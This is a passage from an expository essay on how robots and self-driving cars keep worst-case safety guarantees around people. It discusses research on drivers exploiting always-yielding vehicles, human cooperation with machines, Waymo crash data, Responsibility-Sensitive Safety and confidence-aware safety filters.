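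The consequences depend on the size of the error. If the person approaches at 1.7 m/s, the theorem no longer applies, but the robot has slowed to 0.07 m/s by the time they touch, so this small violation is nearly harmless. A small violation may be more harmful in other settings. For example, a car that crosses in front of an oncoming vehicle with no spare margin could be hit at full speed if that vehicle accelerates slightly more than the bound allows.

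Designers should expect people to exceed some bounds. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) predicts a person's next state with a normal distribution, which has no maximum, and aims for safety only within three standard deviations of the mean. If the predictions are well calibrated, a single measured quantity will fall outside that range about once in 370 predictions, or every 37 seconds on average at ten predictions a second. Most of these moments will be harmless because the person is far away or moving away from the robot, but they are too frequent to treat as freak events.

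The obvious remedy is a wider bound, but the robot must then keep a larger gap to allow for a runner, which makes it more likely to freeze. If contact with a stationary robot counts as a failure, the wider bound may also leave no safe states.

The robot can instead monitor its assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues describe how to turn their proofs into monitors that check the conditions while the robot is operating. A robot that measures someone's speed at 3 m/s can then detect that its 1.6 m/s bound is wrong and slow down before the person is close. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes how to adjust the set of states to avoid as the robot becomes more or less confident in its predictions of the person. Both approaches help when the robot can see a runner from ten metres away, but they help much less when someone walks normally until the last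 half-second and then lunges, because the robot may already be too close to stop when it detects the violation.

### Drivers who learn that the robot will yield

Even a correct bound on what people can do doesn't describe how their habits may change after many encounters with the robot. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) argues that drivers will learn to cut in on cars that always yield, and that this can increase the risk for everyone.

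The paper's main example is two cars meeting on a narrow road with gravel on either side. If both cooperate, they slow down and pass on the paved part. If the human doesn't slow down, a robot car that keeps its safety distance has to drive onto the gravel, where it may crash. A simulation of this scene produced rewards and risks for four types of encounter. The table shows the results for Type A, which the paper compares to a junction with stop signs. It lists the robot's reward, then the human's, then the number of crashes per 100,000 encounters.

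| | Human yields | Human goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot yields** | 65.5, 65.5; 78 crashes | 17.9, 96.8; 109 crashes |
| **Robot goes** | 96.8, 17.9; 109 crashes | −69.2, −69.2; 147 crashes |

The rewards have the same order as in the merge, but crash risk is now separate from the rewards, and the humans in the model respond only to the rewards. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that people can't estimate from experience how likely such rare events are and tend to play down long-term risks.

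Let p be the share of humans who yield. One of the learning rules in the paper, known as replicator dynamics, is

rate of change of p = p × (reward for yielding − average reward)

A human facing a robot that always yields gets 65.5 by yielding and 96.8 by going. If humans yield a fraction p of the time, their average payoff is 65.5p + 96.8(1 − p), and p changes at a rate of −31.3p(1 − p). This rate is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1, so p falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same happens when this rule for how p changes is mixed with two others.

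If 90 percent of humans yield at first, there are about 81 crashes per 100,000 encounters (0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 109). Once only the robot yields, there are 109, about a third more.

The robot can prevent this by yielding less often. If it yields with probability q, a human expects

65.5q + 17.9(1 − q) from yielding

96.8q − 69.2(1 − q) from going

These are equal when q is about 0.736. If the robot yields slightly less often than that, the model's humans do better by yielding, and they learn to do so every time. The robot then goes first in about 26 percent of encounters, and the crash rate approaches 0.736 × 78 + 0.264 × 109, or about 86 per 100,000. If both sides instead play the mixed Nash equilibrium, each yielding with probability 0.736, they sometimes go at the same time, and the rate is about 95 per 100,000.

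### How strong is the exploitation argument?

The calculation is correct, but it shows only that always yielding is dangerous if enough people exploit the robot. At the start, when 90 percent of humans cooperate, the yielding robot has 81 crashes per 100,000 encounters, fewer than the 86 that the proposed policy eventually achieves. Always yielding remains safer as long as more than about 74 percent of humans cooperate. Zhang and colleagues assume that cooperation will fall below this level, because their learning rules drive the share of cooperative humans to zero whenever going has the higher reward. They cite experiments in which people exploited cooperative bots, but their own study had no human participants.

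The assumption that humans ignore crash risk matters just as much. Going instead of yielding adds 31 crashes per 100,000 encounters, or about one in 3,200. If going saved the human five seconds each time and the extra risk were theirs, it would be worthwhile only if they considered a crash no worse than losing about four and a half hours. Few drivers would knowingly accept that trade. But they may not notice a risk this small, and in the narrow-road example they have less reason to care because the car on the gravel is the robot's.

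The model also assumes that the crash risk is the same whichever side yields, which hides a change in who bears it. When the robot always yields, it ends up on the gravel. Under the proposed policy, a cooperative human ends up there in about a quarter of encounters, if the example works the same way in reverse. The human's average reward falls from 96.8 to about 53, while the robot's rises from 17.9 to about 74. The total increases by roughly a tenth, but human drivers might reasonably object to a safety policy that makes them worse off and moves the danger onto them.

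Always yielding is riskier in some types of encounter but not in others. In two of the four types, risk is lowest when one side yields and the other goes. In Type D, high-speed lane changing, there are 44 crashes per 100,000 encounters when only one car yields and 57 when both do, because slowing down in fast traffic is dangerous. Drivers who exploit a robot that always yields therefore make Type D encounters safer.

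Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including that people have only two possible intentions and can't change them during an encounter. Their model also treats any robot that doesn't yield as ignoring its safety distance. A real robot with a safety filter could hold its course outside the unsafe set and yield only at its edge. Drivers would then gain less by testing it, and the robot would keep its guarantee. This wouldn't stop someone who cuts in sharply enough to trigger the filter every time, but fines for dangerous driving could deter that without the robot having to take risks.

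*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) reaches a related conclusion by treating road crossing as a game of chicken. Pedestrians now hesitate to step in front of a car because the driver might not stop. Driverless cars will be cautious, so pedestrians will be able to cross with impunity. Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian loses 1 unit of utility by waiting and 10,000 by being hit. They should step out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below 1 in 10,000. A car with a credible safety guarantee meets that condition, so the guarantee gives people a reason to walk in front of it.

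In Millard-Ball's model, the main drawback is delay. Driverless cars might be so slow in cities that people are reluctant to use them, or neighbourhoods might become better places to walk. A passenger would probably call the delay a failure of worst-case planning, but a pedestrian might not. Pedestrians may also become dangerously careless about distance. If one steps out five metres in front of a fast car, the car is immediately in the unsafe set, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

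## Do real people behave like opponents, like rational players, or like neither?

Zhang and colleagues used a model, without human participants, to predict that drivers will learn to cut in on a car that always yields. Other researchers have watched people around real robots, paid people to play games against machines, and counted crashes. They found four kinds of behaviour: hostile, self-interested, inattentive or mistaken, and cooperative. The same person can show several of these. For example, a driver may let one car in and be looking at a phone by the next junction.

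### Getting in the robot's way

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić and colleagues, 2015) and a companion paper concern a robot in a shopping mall hallway. Children sometimes insulted it, repeatedly blocked its path, and kicked and punched it. These observations show that the behaviour exists, but to know how common it is, we would also have to count the children who walked past and left the robot alone.

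Adults do milder versions of this. In the CityMobil2 project, driverless minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, stopped for anyone who stepped in front of them. *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) reports that some pedestrians appeared to learn this within a few days and began stepping out on purpose. Such incidents happened about once every three hours. In most cases the pedestrians did it for fun, according to *Game Theory For Self-Driving Cars* (Camara and Fox, 2020). *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) analysed 22 hours of video from the two cities, which would contain about seven incidents at that rate. With so few incidents, the true rate could be anything from one every 90 minutes to one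 every eight hours.

These people are opponents only in a limited sense. They want the robot to stop, so the game is close to zero-sum if it is scored by the robot's progress, but avoiding a collision is still a shared goal. The adversary in the worst-case safety model tries to cause one.

Better planning can't do much about a determined blocker. If someone stands in front of a robot in a narrow corridor, the robot can't guarantee any progress. Stopping may even be the wrong response if the people around a robotaxi want to hurt its passenger, since passive safety covers only the harm that a moving vehicle does to others. A vandal who damages a parked delivery robot is hostile, but no model of how to move would help the robot.

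### Taking advantage when it pays

Most people who push in front of a robot probably just want to get somewhere sooner. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (*Algorithm exploitation*, 2021) tested whether people take advantage of machines more readily than of each other. Each participant played a single game for small sums of money, with either an anonymous human or an AI that imitated human choices. Both players chose at once, except in the Trust game, where the second player chose after seeing the first cooperate.

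| Game | Points for defecting against a cooperator, instead of cooperating | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 100 instead of 70 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 instead of 70 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 100 instead of 70 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 50 instead of 100 | 86% | 80% |

Participants cooperated significantly less with the AI than with humans in the three games where defecting could earn them more points, but not in the stag hunt, where it would have lost them points. They expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting machines.

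The second player in the Trust game is much like a driver who is certain that a robot car will yield. Suppose this player values each point for the other side at c times a point of their own, much like the courtesy term a designer might give a robot. They should cooperate if 70 + 70c is more than 100, which requires c to be above about 0.43. By this measure, three quarters of participants valued a human's points that highly, but only a third valued an AI's as much. A driver model fitted to traffic between humans will therefore probably overestimate how readily people make room for a car they know is driverless.

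Chicken has the same order of payoffs as the merge. If both players yield, they get 70 points each. If only one yields, that player gets 20, and if both go, they get nothing. If the AI yielded as often as the human players did, going would have earned about 69 points on average and yielding about 55. A selfish player who knew this would always go, yet 56 percent of participants yielded to the AI. Some of them may have been considerate. Others may have wanted to guarantee themselves at least 20 points, the maximin choice. We can't tell from a single decision which motive a player had.

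The result for Chicken is weaker than the result for Trust. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and a two-sided test would put the p-value for Chicken at about 0.05. A "crash" also cost a participant only 40 cents more than yielding to a co-player who went ahead, so the experiment measured willingness to take advantage of a machine, not to risk an injury.

The effect also varies between studies. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in cooperation with human and artificial partners in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In repeated games, though, people cooperated less with an artificial agent, even one that acted on behalf of a human. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), 600 participants in Japan cooperated as much with the AI as with humans in the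 Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. That paper's American figures come from the 2021 study, so they aren't new evidence that Americans exploit machines. The Japanese result suggests that designers should check a driver model before using it in another country.

Repeated games matter more for a fleet of identical cars, which people will meet many times. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. They told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Participants cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed they were playing a bot. The difference wasn't significant in the first round but was by the second, regardless of what the partner had just done. Telling another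 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human had almost no effect.

The bot nevertheless held cooperation steady over the 50 rounds, while cooperation between humans declined. It rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished persistent defection. A robot car that always yields cannot punish anyone. It is more like the bots that always cooperated in an experiment by Shirado and Christakis, cited by Zhang and colleagues. Most people ended up exploiting those bots.

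A general-sum model can represent all this if the person's payoffs depend on who they believe they are dealing with and can change with experience. Much of the driving research in earlier sections fitted one fixed objective to people who thought the other car had a driver, or who didn't know whether it did.

### Chicken on foot

Fox, Camara and their co-workers tried to bring the game closer to a real road with *sequential chicken*, in which a pedestrian and a car approach an unmarked junction along rows of squares. At each turn, both choose whether to move one square or two, without knowing the other's choice. Both lose a little for every turn and much more if they collide. If both play optimally, there must be some chance of a collision, because otherwise the pedestrian could always go first and the car would make no progress.

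Camara and Fox describe two early tests that involved no danger. In a board-game version, players cared more about saving time than about avoiding collisions, and they collided more often when the researchers offered chocolate as a prize. When people walked the squares themselves, their play was mostly close to optimal, with 11 percent deviating, but they still cared more about saving time than about avoiding collisions. Camara and Fox attribute this to how safe the experiment was.

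Camara, Dickinson and Fox therefore moved the game into virtual reality. Staff and students at the University of Lincoln walked towards a road as a simulated car approached at 30 km/h. The car could slow to 15 km/h to let them cross but never stopped completely. The eleven participants in the first experiment crossed before the car in 6 of 55 encounters, and the nine in the second did so in 12 of 130. A third experiment used a small vehicle on a park path, and its six participants crossed first in 30 of 88 encounters. The researchers attributed the increase to the small vehicle's lower minimum speed of 4 km/h, but the setting and the vehicle's size had also changed.

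Camara and colleagues estimated that participants cared 330 times as much about avoiding a crash as about saving 0.02 seconds. Taken literally, this means that being hit by a car is no worse than a 6.6-second delay. They acknowledge that their data may not distinguish this ratio from an unlimited aversion to crashing. *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Merat, Camara and colleagues, 2024) reports a ratio of only about 8 for an earlier version of the experiment. The experiments are good evidence that people hang back from a car that keeps coming, but they are not good evidence of how much time people would give up to avoid a collision.

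They also don't support a very strict idea of rationality. To fit the second and third experiments, the model had to treat 32 and 21 percent of people's actions, respectively, as random. A random choice between two speeds will often match the best one, so fewer actions than that were mistakes. Nobody told the participants that the car was automated, so the results don't show whether people would have been bolder with a car they knew to be driverless.

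### Making room

In La Rochelle and Trikala, people knew the minibuses were driving themselves because there was no driver on board. Madigan and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists appeared to leave the minibuses as much space as possible where the layout allowed it. On narrow stretches, cyclists often rode close alongside instead of waiting for the minibus to pass. Women and older people were more likely to be cautious.

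Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (2021), in *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?*, report less considerate behaviour from Norwegian trials, where road users overtook dangerously and failed to give way. They also report abrupt stops by the shuttles. An advantage of field video is that people are risking their own safety and mostly aren't trying to please a researcher. But drivers also overtake slow buses driven by people, so video of a shuttle can't show on its own how much of this behaviour is a response to automation. It also can't show whether a pedestrian who keeps clear is being considerate or just careful, and the general-sum model predicts the same movement in either case.

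Experiments can separate these motives better, and some find that people often cooperate with machines. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80 percent of participants cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether it was human or an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot and also found high cooperation.

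These partners could communicate with the participants, which a car can do only crudely. Being as helpful as possible doesn't seem to be enough either. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested AI agents with a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona on 1,152 people. Only the fair agents, which occasionally broke their promises, drew as much cooperation as humans do from each other. If this carries over to traffic, a robot that sometimes takes its turn may get more cooperation than one that always waits. The behavior of the ten drivers who made room for Sadigh's merging car is consistent with that, though people also brake for a car that has pulled in front of them simply to avoid a crash.

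### People who weren't looking

We can't learn much about inattention from these experiments, because taking part in one makes people pay attention. Crash records are a better source, since they include whatever people happened to be doing.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reported that driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute's president, David Harkey, contrasted the cars with the human drivers they share the road with, who can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive.

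The comparison, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones. Companies report even trivial incidents involving automated vehicles, so the researchers read each description and excluded the 78 percent they judged too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police. The result is fairly sensitive to that judgement. If they should have excluded only 70 percent, and the same share applies to Waymo's cars, the reduction would be about 56 percent instead of 68. Waymo's cars didn't use freeways during the study, so the study provides no evidence about merging at high speed.

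InsideEVs reported that an earlier study, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, also found significantly lower crash rates than for human drivers. Waymo's own engineers wrote the study, though it passed peer review. Waymo's *New Study* (2025) reports a comparison of 11 types of crash with human benchmarks, which is more informative than a single total.

Waymo's total crash rate doesn't show who hit whom, but we can use it to roughly infer whether its cars compensate for other drivers' mistakes. Suppose every crash involved two vehicles and exactly one driver was at fault. The average driver would then be blameless in half of their crashes, so a robot that never made a mistake, but also never compensated for anyone else's, would have half as many crashes as the average driver. Waymo's cars have about a third as many. On this assumption, they must be avoiding some crashes that other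 people would have caused, although easier routes or errors in sorting the incidents could also explain the difference.

The totals don't show how individual crashes happened. According to Streetsblog SF (2026), an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian as she crossed the street in Arizona in 2018, and a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in 2026. Streetsblog SF also reports that a human driver struck a woman in 2023 and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet. Her movement into the robotaxi's path wasn't a best response, because another car had just hit her.

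The human-in-isolation model probably best describes a driver during the second or two when they aren't looking. The worst-case model also covers the driver if they stay within the action bound, but it includes many actions that an inattentive driver is very unlikely to take.

### How much the rare cases matter

Most people, most of the time, seem to avoid collisions and pursue their own goals with some regard for others, so a general-sum model better describes a typical encounter. But crashes aren't typical encounters, and a few inattentive drivers can account for most of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 99.9 percent of drivers who meet a robot are attentive and crash once in ten million encounters, while the other 0.1 percent aren't looking and crash once in a thousand. In a billion encounters, the attentive drivers have about 100 crashes and the inattentive ones have 1,000,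 or about 91 percent of the total.

Small studies can easily miss behaviour this rare. If something never happens in n independent encounters, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. For the 55 encounters in the first virtual-reality experiment, that is more than 5 percent, and it would be higher if we accounted for there being only 11 participants. Even an event that never occurred in 50 million miles of driving could happen as often as once every 17 million miles. A fleet that drives a few million miles a week would then encounter it several times a year.

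## Can a worst-case guarantee be kept against fewer human actions?

A driver who has slowed down to let a robot car merge could still accelerate as hard as the engine allows. Very few drivers would do this, but the worst-case model includes it. Several methods keep the zero-sum safety game but remove such unlikely actions from the human player's options. The robot can then make more progress, but its guarantee covers fewer human actions.

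Let U be the full action bound and Û a smaller set of actions inside it. The reachability computation stays the same, except that the human now chooses from Û:

H(x, p) = max over r of min over h in Û of p · f(x, r, h)

Removing options can't lower a minimum, so V is at least as high as before in every state, and the unsafe set shrinks or stays the same. If the robot starts outside the new unsafe set and the person's actions stay inside Û, the theorem still holds.

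Under the full bound, the person in the corridor can approach at up to 1.6 m/s, and the safe gap is 1.31 m. If the robot rules out speeds above 0.8 m/s, the safe gap falls to 0.83 m. But if the person then walks at 1.6 m/s, the two make contact about a third of a second after the robot begins to react, while the robot is still moving at 0.52 m/s. At gaps between 0.83 and 1.31 m, the robot's safety therefore depends on an assumption about how this person will walk. Designers can base that assumption on a rule or a prediction, or avoid it by keeping the full bound for safety and using predictions only to plan.

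### A predictive planner above a worst-case filter

Hu proposes this layered design in *From Gambits to Assurances*, in which a wrong prediction delays the robot but its safety still depends only on U.

Leung and colleagues built their lane-swapping car this way. Its planner used a probabilistic model of how drivers respond to the robot, which serves the same purpose as a general-sum game, though it isn't strictly one. The planner updated its path about three times a second. A lower-level controller followed the path, running 100 times a second, and applied the safety condition only when V was 0.05 or less.

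The robot was a full-size car. In most tests, it had to avoid a virtual car that a person drove with a joystick, and it always knew the virtual car's exact position. The researchers also slowed the manoeuvre from motorway speeds of about 28 m/s to about 8 m/s. In a few preliminary tests at 4 m/s, the robot used its own sensors to track a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car.

The robot avoided collisions, but V fell below zero in every test, both on the track and in simulation. According to the theorem, this shouldn't happen to a robot that starts outside the unsafe set. Leung and colleagues attribute it mainly to the steering. Their calculation assumed the robot could turn its wheels instantly, but the real steering takes about two seconds to move from one limit to the other, and V could fall from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. In these tests V measures the distance between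 the outlines of the two cars, so at −0.3 a perfectly hostile driver could have forced them to overlap by 30 cm. The tests support the layered design but don't confirm the guarantee, because the robot partly depended on the other driver not being perfectly hostile.

A higher threshold would give the steering more time. But V is only about 0.5 when the cars drive side by side in their own lanes, so a threshold above that would stop the robot from swapping lanes even with a careful driver. A better solution would be to add the steering angle to the state. The state already has seven dimensions, though, and computing V on a coarse grid took about 70 hours.

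The filter also had no information about the edge of the road, and in some of the faster runs the car swerved completely outside the lanes. Leung and colleagues tried two remedies in simulation. When they computed a second unsafe set for a roadside wall, the robot didn't react to the wall until the last moment and then braked almost to a stop. When they instead made the controller keep its whole planned path clear of the wall, the robot steered back smoothly. A wall doesn't move, so the robot gains nothing by treating it as an opponent. However, the unsafe set for the human car was computed without the wall, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who pushes the robot towards it.

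Another simulation removed the worst-case layer to test whether the robot needed it. Instead, the robot kept clear of the path the other car would follow if it held its speed and heading, and updated this prediction at every step. When the other car curved into the robot's lane, the two collided.

Layering protects the robot from a bad prediction but limits how much it gains from a good one. Merging cars have to come close to each other, and at close range a filter that uses the full bound will override plans that would have worked.

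### Limits from a rule of the road

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guards only against human actions that a careful driver should have to allow for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the fact that a car surrounded by other cars cannot ensure that none of them hits it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law.

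Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the result as a set of rules that guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance behind another car. As *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) writes it, with the letters changed slightly:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

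Here v_r is the speed of the robot, which is behind, and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The robot takes up to ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at B at most. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
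|---|---|
| Robot travels at 20 m/s for 0.5 s | 10.0 m |
| Robot accelerates during that time | + 0.25 m |
| Robot brakes from 21 m/s at 4 m/s² | + 55.1 m |
| Front car brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² | − 25.0 m |
| **Safe distance** | **40.4 m** |

If the front car could stop instantly, the last subtracted distance would be zero and the robot would need a gap of 65.4 m. The limit on the front car's braking shortens the required gap by 25 m. If every car kept these distances and was 5 m long, a lane could carry about 1,590 cars an hour with the limit and about 1,020 without it.

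RSS is still a worst-case model, because the robot must be ready for the front car to brake at the full 8 m/s² at any moment. It also works much like a safety filter. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains, a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake however it likes within its limits. Once the distance is too short, the car must carry out a prescribed evasive manoeuvre, called the *proper response*, within the response time.

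Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s², so that it stops in 20 m instead of 25 m. A robot that left a gap of 40.4 m will hit it at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) if the robot does the minimum the formula allows, accelerating during its response time and then braking at only 4 m/s². If the robot had held its speed during the response time, it would have stopped about 40 cm short of the front car. Braking at 4.4 m/s² would also have prevented the collision, even with the acceleration. Pessimistic assumptions about the robot can therefore make up for a small error in the assumptions about people. They would not be enough if the front car hit a stalled lorry, which would stop it far faster than any brakes.

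Under RSS, the party that failed to make the proper response is responsible for a collision. This rule gives regulators and courts a clear test, but like safety "modulo fault", it does not cover crashes that other people cause.

### Proof instead of mileage?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that test driving can't show that self-driving cars are safe enough. They put the risk of a fatality at one in a million per hour of human driving and think society will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. By their calculation, showing this would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Even then the evidence would be weak, because a system twice as dangerous as the target would have a 14 percent chance of driving that far without a fatality.

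This is a good argument against relying on mileage alone, but a proof doesn't remove the need for data on rare events. To conclude that a car will kill someone less than once in a billion hours, we also need to know that fatal crashes caused by other drivers exceeding the limits the proof assumes are rarer than that. RSS can leave those crashes out only because it counts them as someone else's fault. The proof still helps because one set of data on how people drive can serve for every version of the software, as long as people don't drive differently around it.

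### Which numbers should the rule use?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the parameter values to be settled with regulators. In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE issued a standard on the subject, IEEE 2846. It lists the minimum assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a self-driving car's safety models must include. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines such behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

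The standard sets out the limits a robot must assume on other road users' behaviour in common driving situations. When the robot follows another vehicle, the limit is on how hard that vehicle will brake. When it drives beside someone, the limits are on their sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. The overview gives symbols for these limits but no values. As a regulatory precedent, it cites a German rule that lets designers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would raise the safe distance in the example from 40.4 to 45.4 m. It also cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which counts any braking above 5 m/s² by the automated system as an emergency manoeuvre.

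IEEE also reviewed 30 technical documents for measurements of how road users move. The maximum pedestrian speeds it found vary widely. The table applies three of them to the corridor robot.

| Highest pedestrian speed | Where it comes from | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s | People walking in a laboratory | 1.43 m |
| 4.6 m/s | A jaywalker at a junction | 3.11 m |
| 12.4 m/s | A running jaywalker at a junction | 7.79 m |

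The last figure is close to the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters, so few designers would use it. The 4.6 m/s jaywalker is harder to dismiss because someone evidently measured that speed, and the definition of "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't set a frequency below which a designer may ignore it. Companies that choose 1.8 m/s and 4.6 m/s could both claim to follow the definition, but their robots would keep very different distances from people.

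IEEE's working group notes that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. In a companion document, IEEE (2024) recommends ways to find suitable values for a given situation and update them as it changes. A robot could, for example, assume a lower top speed for someone pushing a pram than for a teenager at a bus stop, but the bound would then depend on a prediction about the individual.

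### Limits from a prediction of this driver

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a general-sum model to limit the human actions in a worst-case filter. The human still plays a zero-sum game against the robot, but only with actions that are reasonably likely under the general-sum model.

The robot doesn't know if the driver is leading or following, so it applies the noisily rational formula to both roles:

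P(h | follower) ∝ exp(β · R_H(x, r, h))

P(h | leader) ∝ exp(β · R_H(x, r*(h), h))

Here r and h are whole plans, r*(h) is the robot's best response to h, and R_H is a reward learned from recorded driving. The robot considers three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), so with two roles it has six hypotheses about the driver, each with a probability. It then repeats these steps:

- It compares the driver's last two seconds of movement with what each hypothesis predicted, and raises the probability of those that fit.
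- It averages the six predictions for the next two seconds, weighted by those probabilities.
- It discards every candidate plan with a probability of 0.001 or less.
- It finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and turning at any moment in any of the remaining plans. These values are the limits of Û.
- It looks up the unsafe set for Û, which the researchers computed beforehand for a range of bounds.

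The fourth step adds some caution because the adversary may brake hard or accelerate at any time, even if one remaining plan brakes hard only at the start and another accelerates only at the end.

*Confidence monitoring* widens the bound again when the model fits badly. If a driver's movements make little sense for either a leader or a follower, the hypotheses with β = 0.1 fit best, because they assign similar probabilities to almost all plans. The robot then discards few plans, and Û grows back towards U. In this method, β measures how far the robot should rely on its model, not just how rational the driver is. A perfectly rational driver who wants something the model leaves out will get a low β.

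The method is sensitive to the number of candidate plans. If there were 1,000 equally likely plans, each would have a probability of 0.001 and the robot would discard them all. Designers therefore have to choose the threshold and the number of plans together.

The merge table can show how quickly the robot's confidence that the driver will yield builds and collapses. Suppose the driver is a follower, the robot has committed to going, and the three values of β start out equally likely. The driver goes anyway with a probability of 25 percent at β = 0.1, and almost never at the other values. The overall probability is therefore about 8 percent, so the robot has to guard against "go". Each time the driver yields, β = 0.1 becomes less likely. If we treat these observations as independent, the probability that the driver goes falls below 0.001 after 17 of them, and the robot removes "go" from the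 bound. If the driver then goes, the probability of β = 0.1 jumps from under 1 percent to 99 percent and "go" returns to the bound at once, but only after the driver has taken the action that the robot had stopped guarding against.

### Cooperative and distracted drivers in simulation

Tian and colleagues tested their filter in simulated roundabout merges and highway lane changes. The robot always used a general-sum planner that treats the driver as a follower. This planner and a filter with the full bound together make up the layered design, so comparing that design with one that uses their filter shows how much a robot can gain by also narrowing the bound. One kind of simulated driver followed the model, a second followed it with more mistakes, and a third, "distracted" kind kept the same steering and acceleration whatever the robot did.

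| Scene and driver | Overrides, full bound | Overrides, adaptive bound | Gain in robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, follows model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout, more mistakes | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway, follows model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway, more mistakes | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

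The paper defines the override measure as a number of time steps but discusses it as if it were a percentage. Either way, the measure fell by about 80 percent in the roundabout when the driver followed the model. It hardly changed with a distracted driver, because the robot went back to guarding against nearly the full bound on the driver's actions. There were no collisions with either filter.

Two further tests each removed part of the method. The first removed confidence monitoring, so the robot still inferred the driver's role but always relied on the model. It collided with the distracted driver in 25 percent of roundabout merges. The second kept confidence monitoring but used a human-in-isolation model, which leaves out the driver's reactions to the robot. The robot never collided with a driver who followed the general-sum model, but its override measure was 24.7, slightly higher than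 the 23.3 with the full bound. Drivers in a merge do react to the robot, so the human-in-isolation model fits badly and the robot never becomes confident enough to narrow the bound.

Each result comes from only 20 interactions, so the collision rate of 25 percent means 5 collisions. The difference between 5 collisions and none is barely significant at the usual level (p is about 0.047 in Fisher's exact test, if the runs were independent). No collisions in 20 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14 percent. These tests are good evidence that the method reduces unnecessary interventions, but weak evidence that it is as safe as the full bound.

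### Replaying 200 real encounters

Tian and colleagues also examined 200 encounters between pairs of cars in recorded traffic, treating one car in each pair as the robot and checking how often it entered each filter's unsafe set. The adaptive filter had smaller unsafe sets and flagged fewer encounters than the full-bound filter. The paper shows these results only in a graph.

A filter that never flagged anything would score even better on this measure, so the researchers added a comparison. They built a third unsafe set with hindsight, by limiting the human driver to the range of actions they actually took over the next two seconds. On average the adaptive set was larger than this one, which is reassuring. But it could still have been too small at some moments, and safety depends on those moments.

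Real drivers were also willing to enter the hindsight set, where the other driver could have hit them using no action more extreme than the ones that driver was about to take. Tian and colleagues attribute this to how they construct the bound and to the zero-sum game itself. The game's adversary can brake or turn as hard as the real driver did, at whatever moment does the most harm, whereas the real driver braked and turned for ordinary reasons. Limiting how hard people can brake and turn doesn't fully capture the fact that they don't want to crash.

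A replay can't show whether the robot would have been safe, because neither recorded car reacts to what the filter would have done.

### When the bound widens too late

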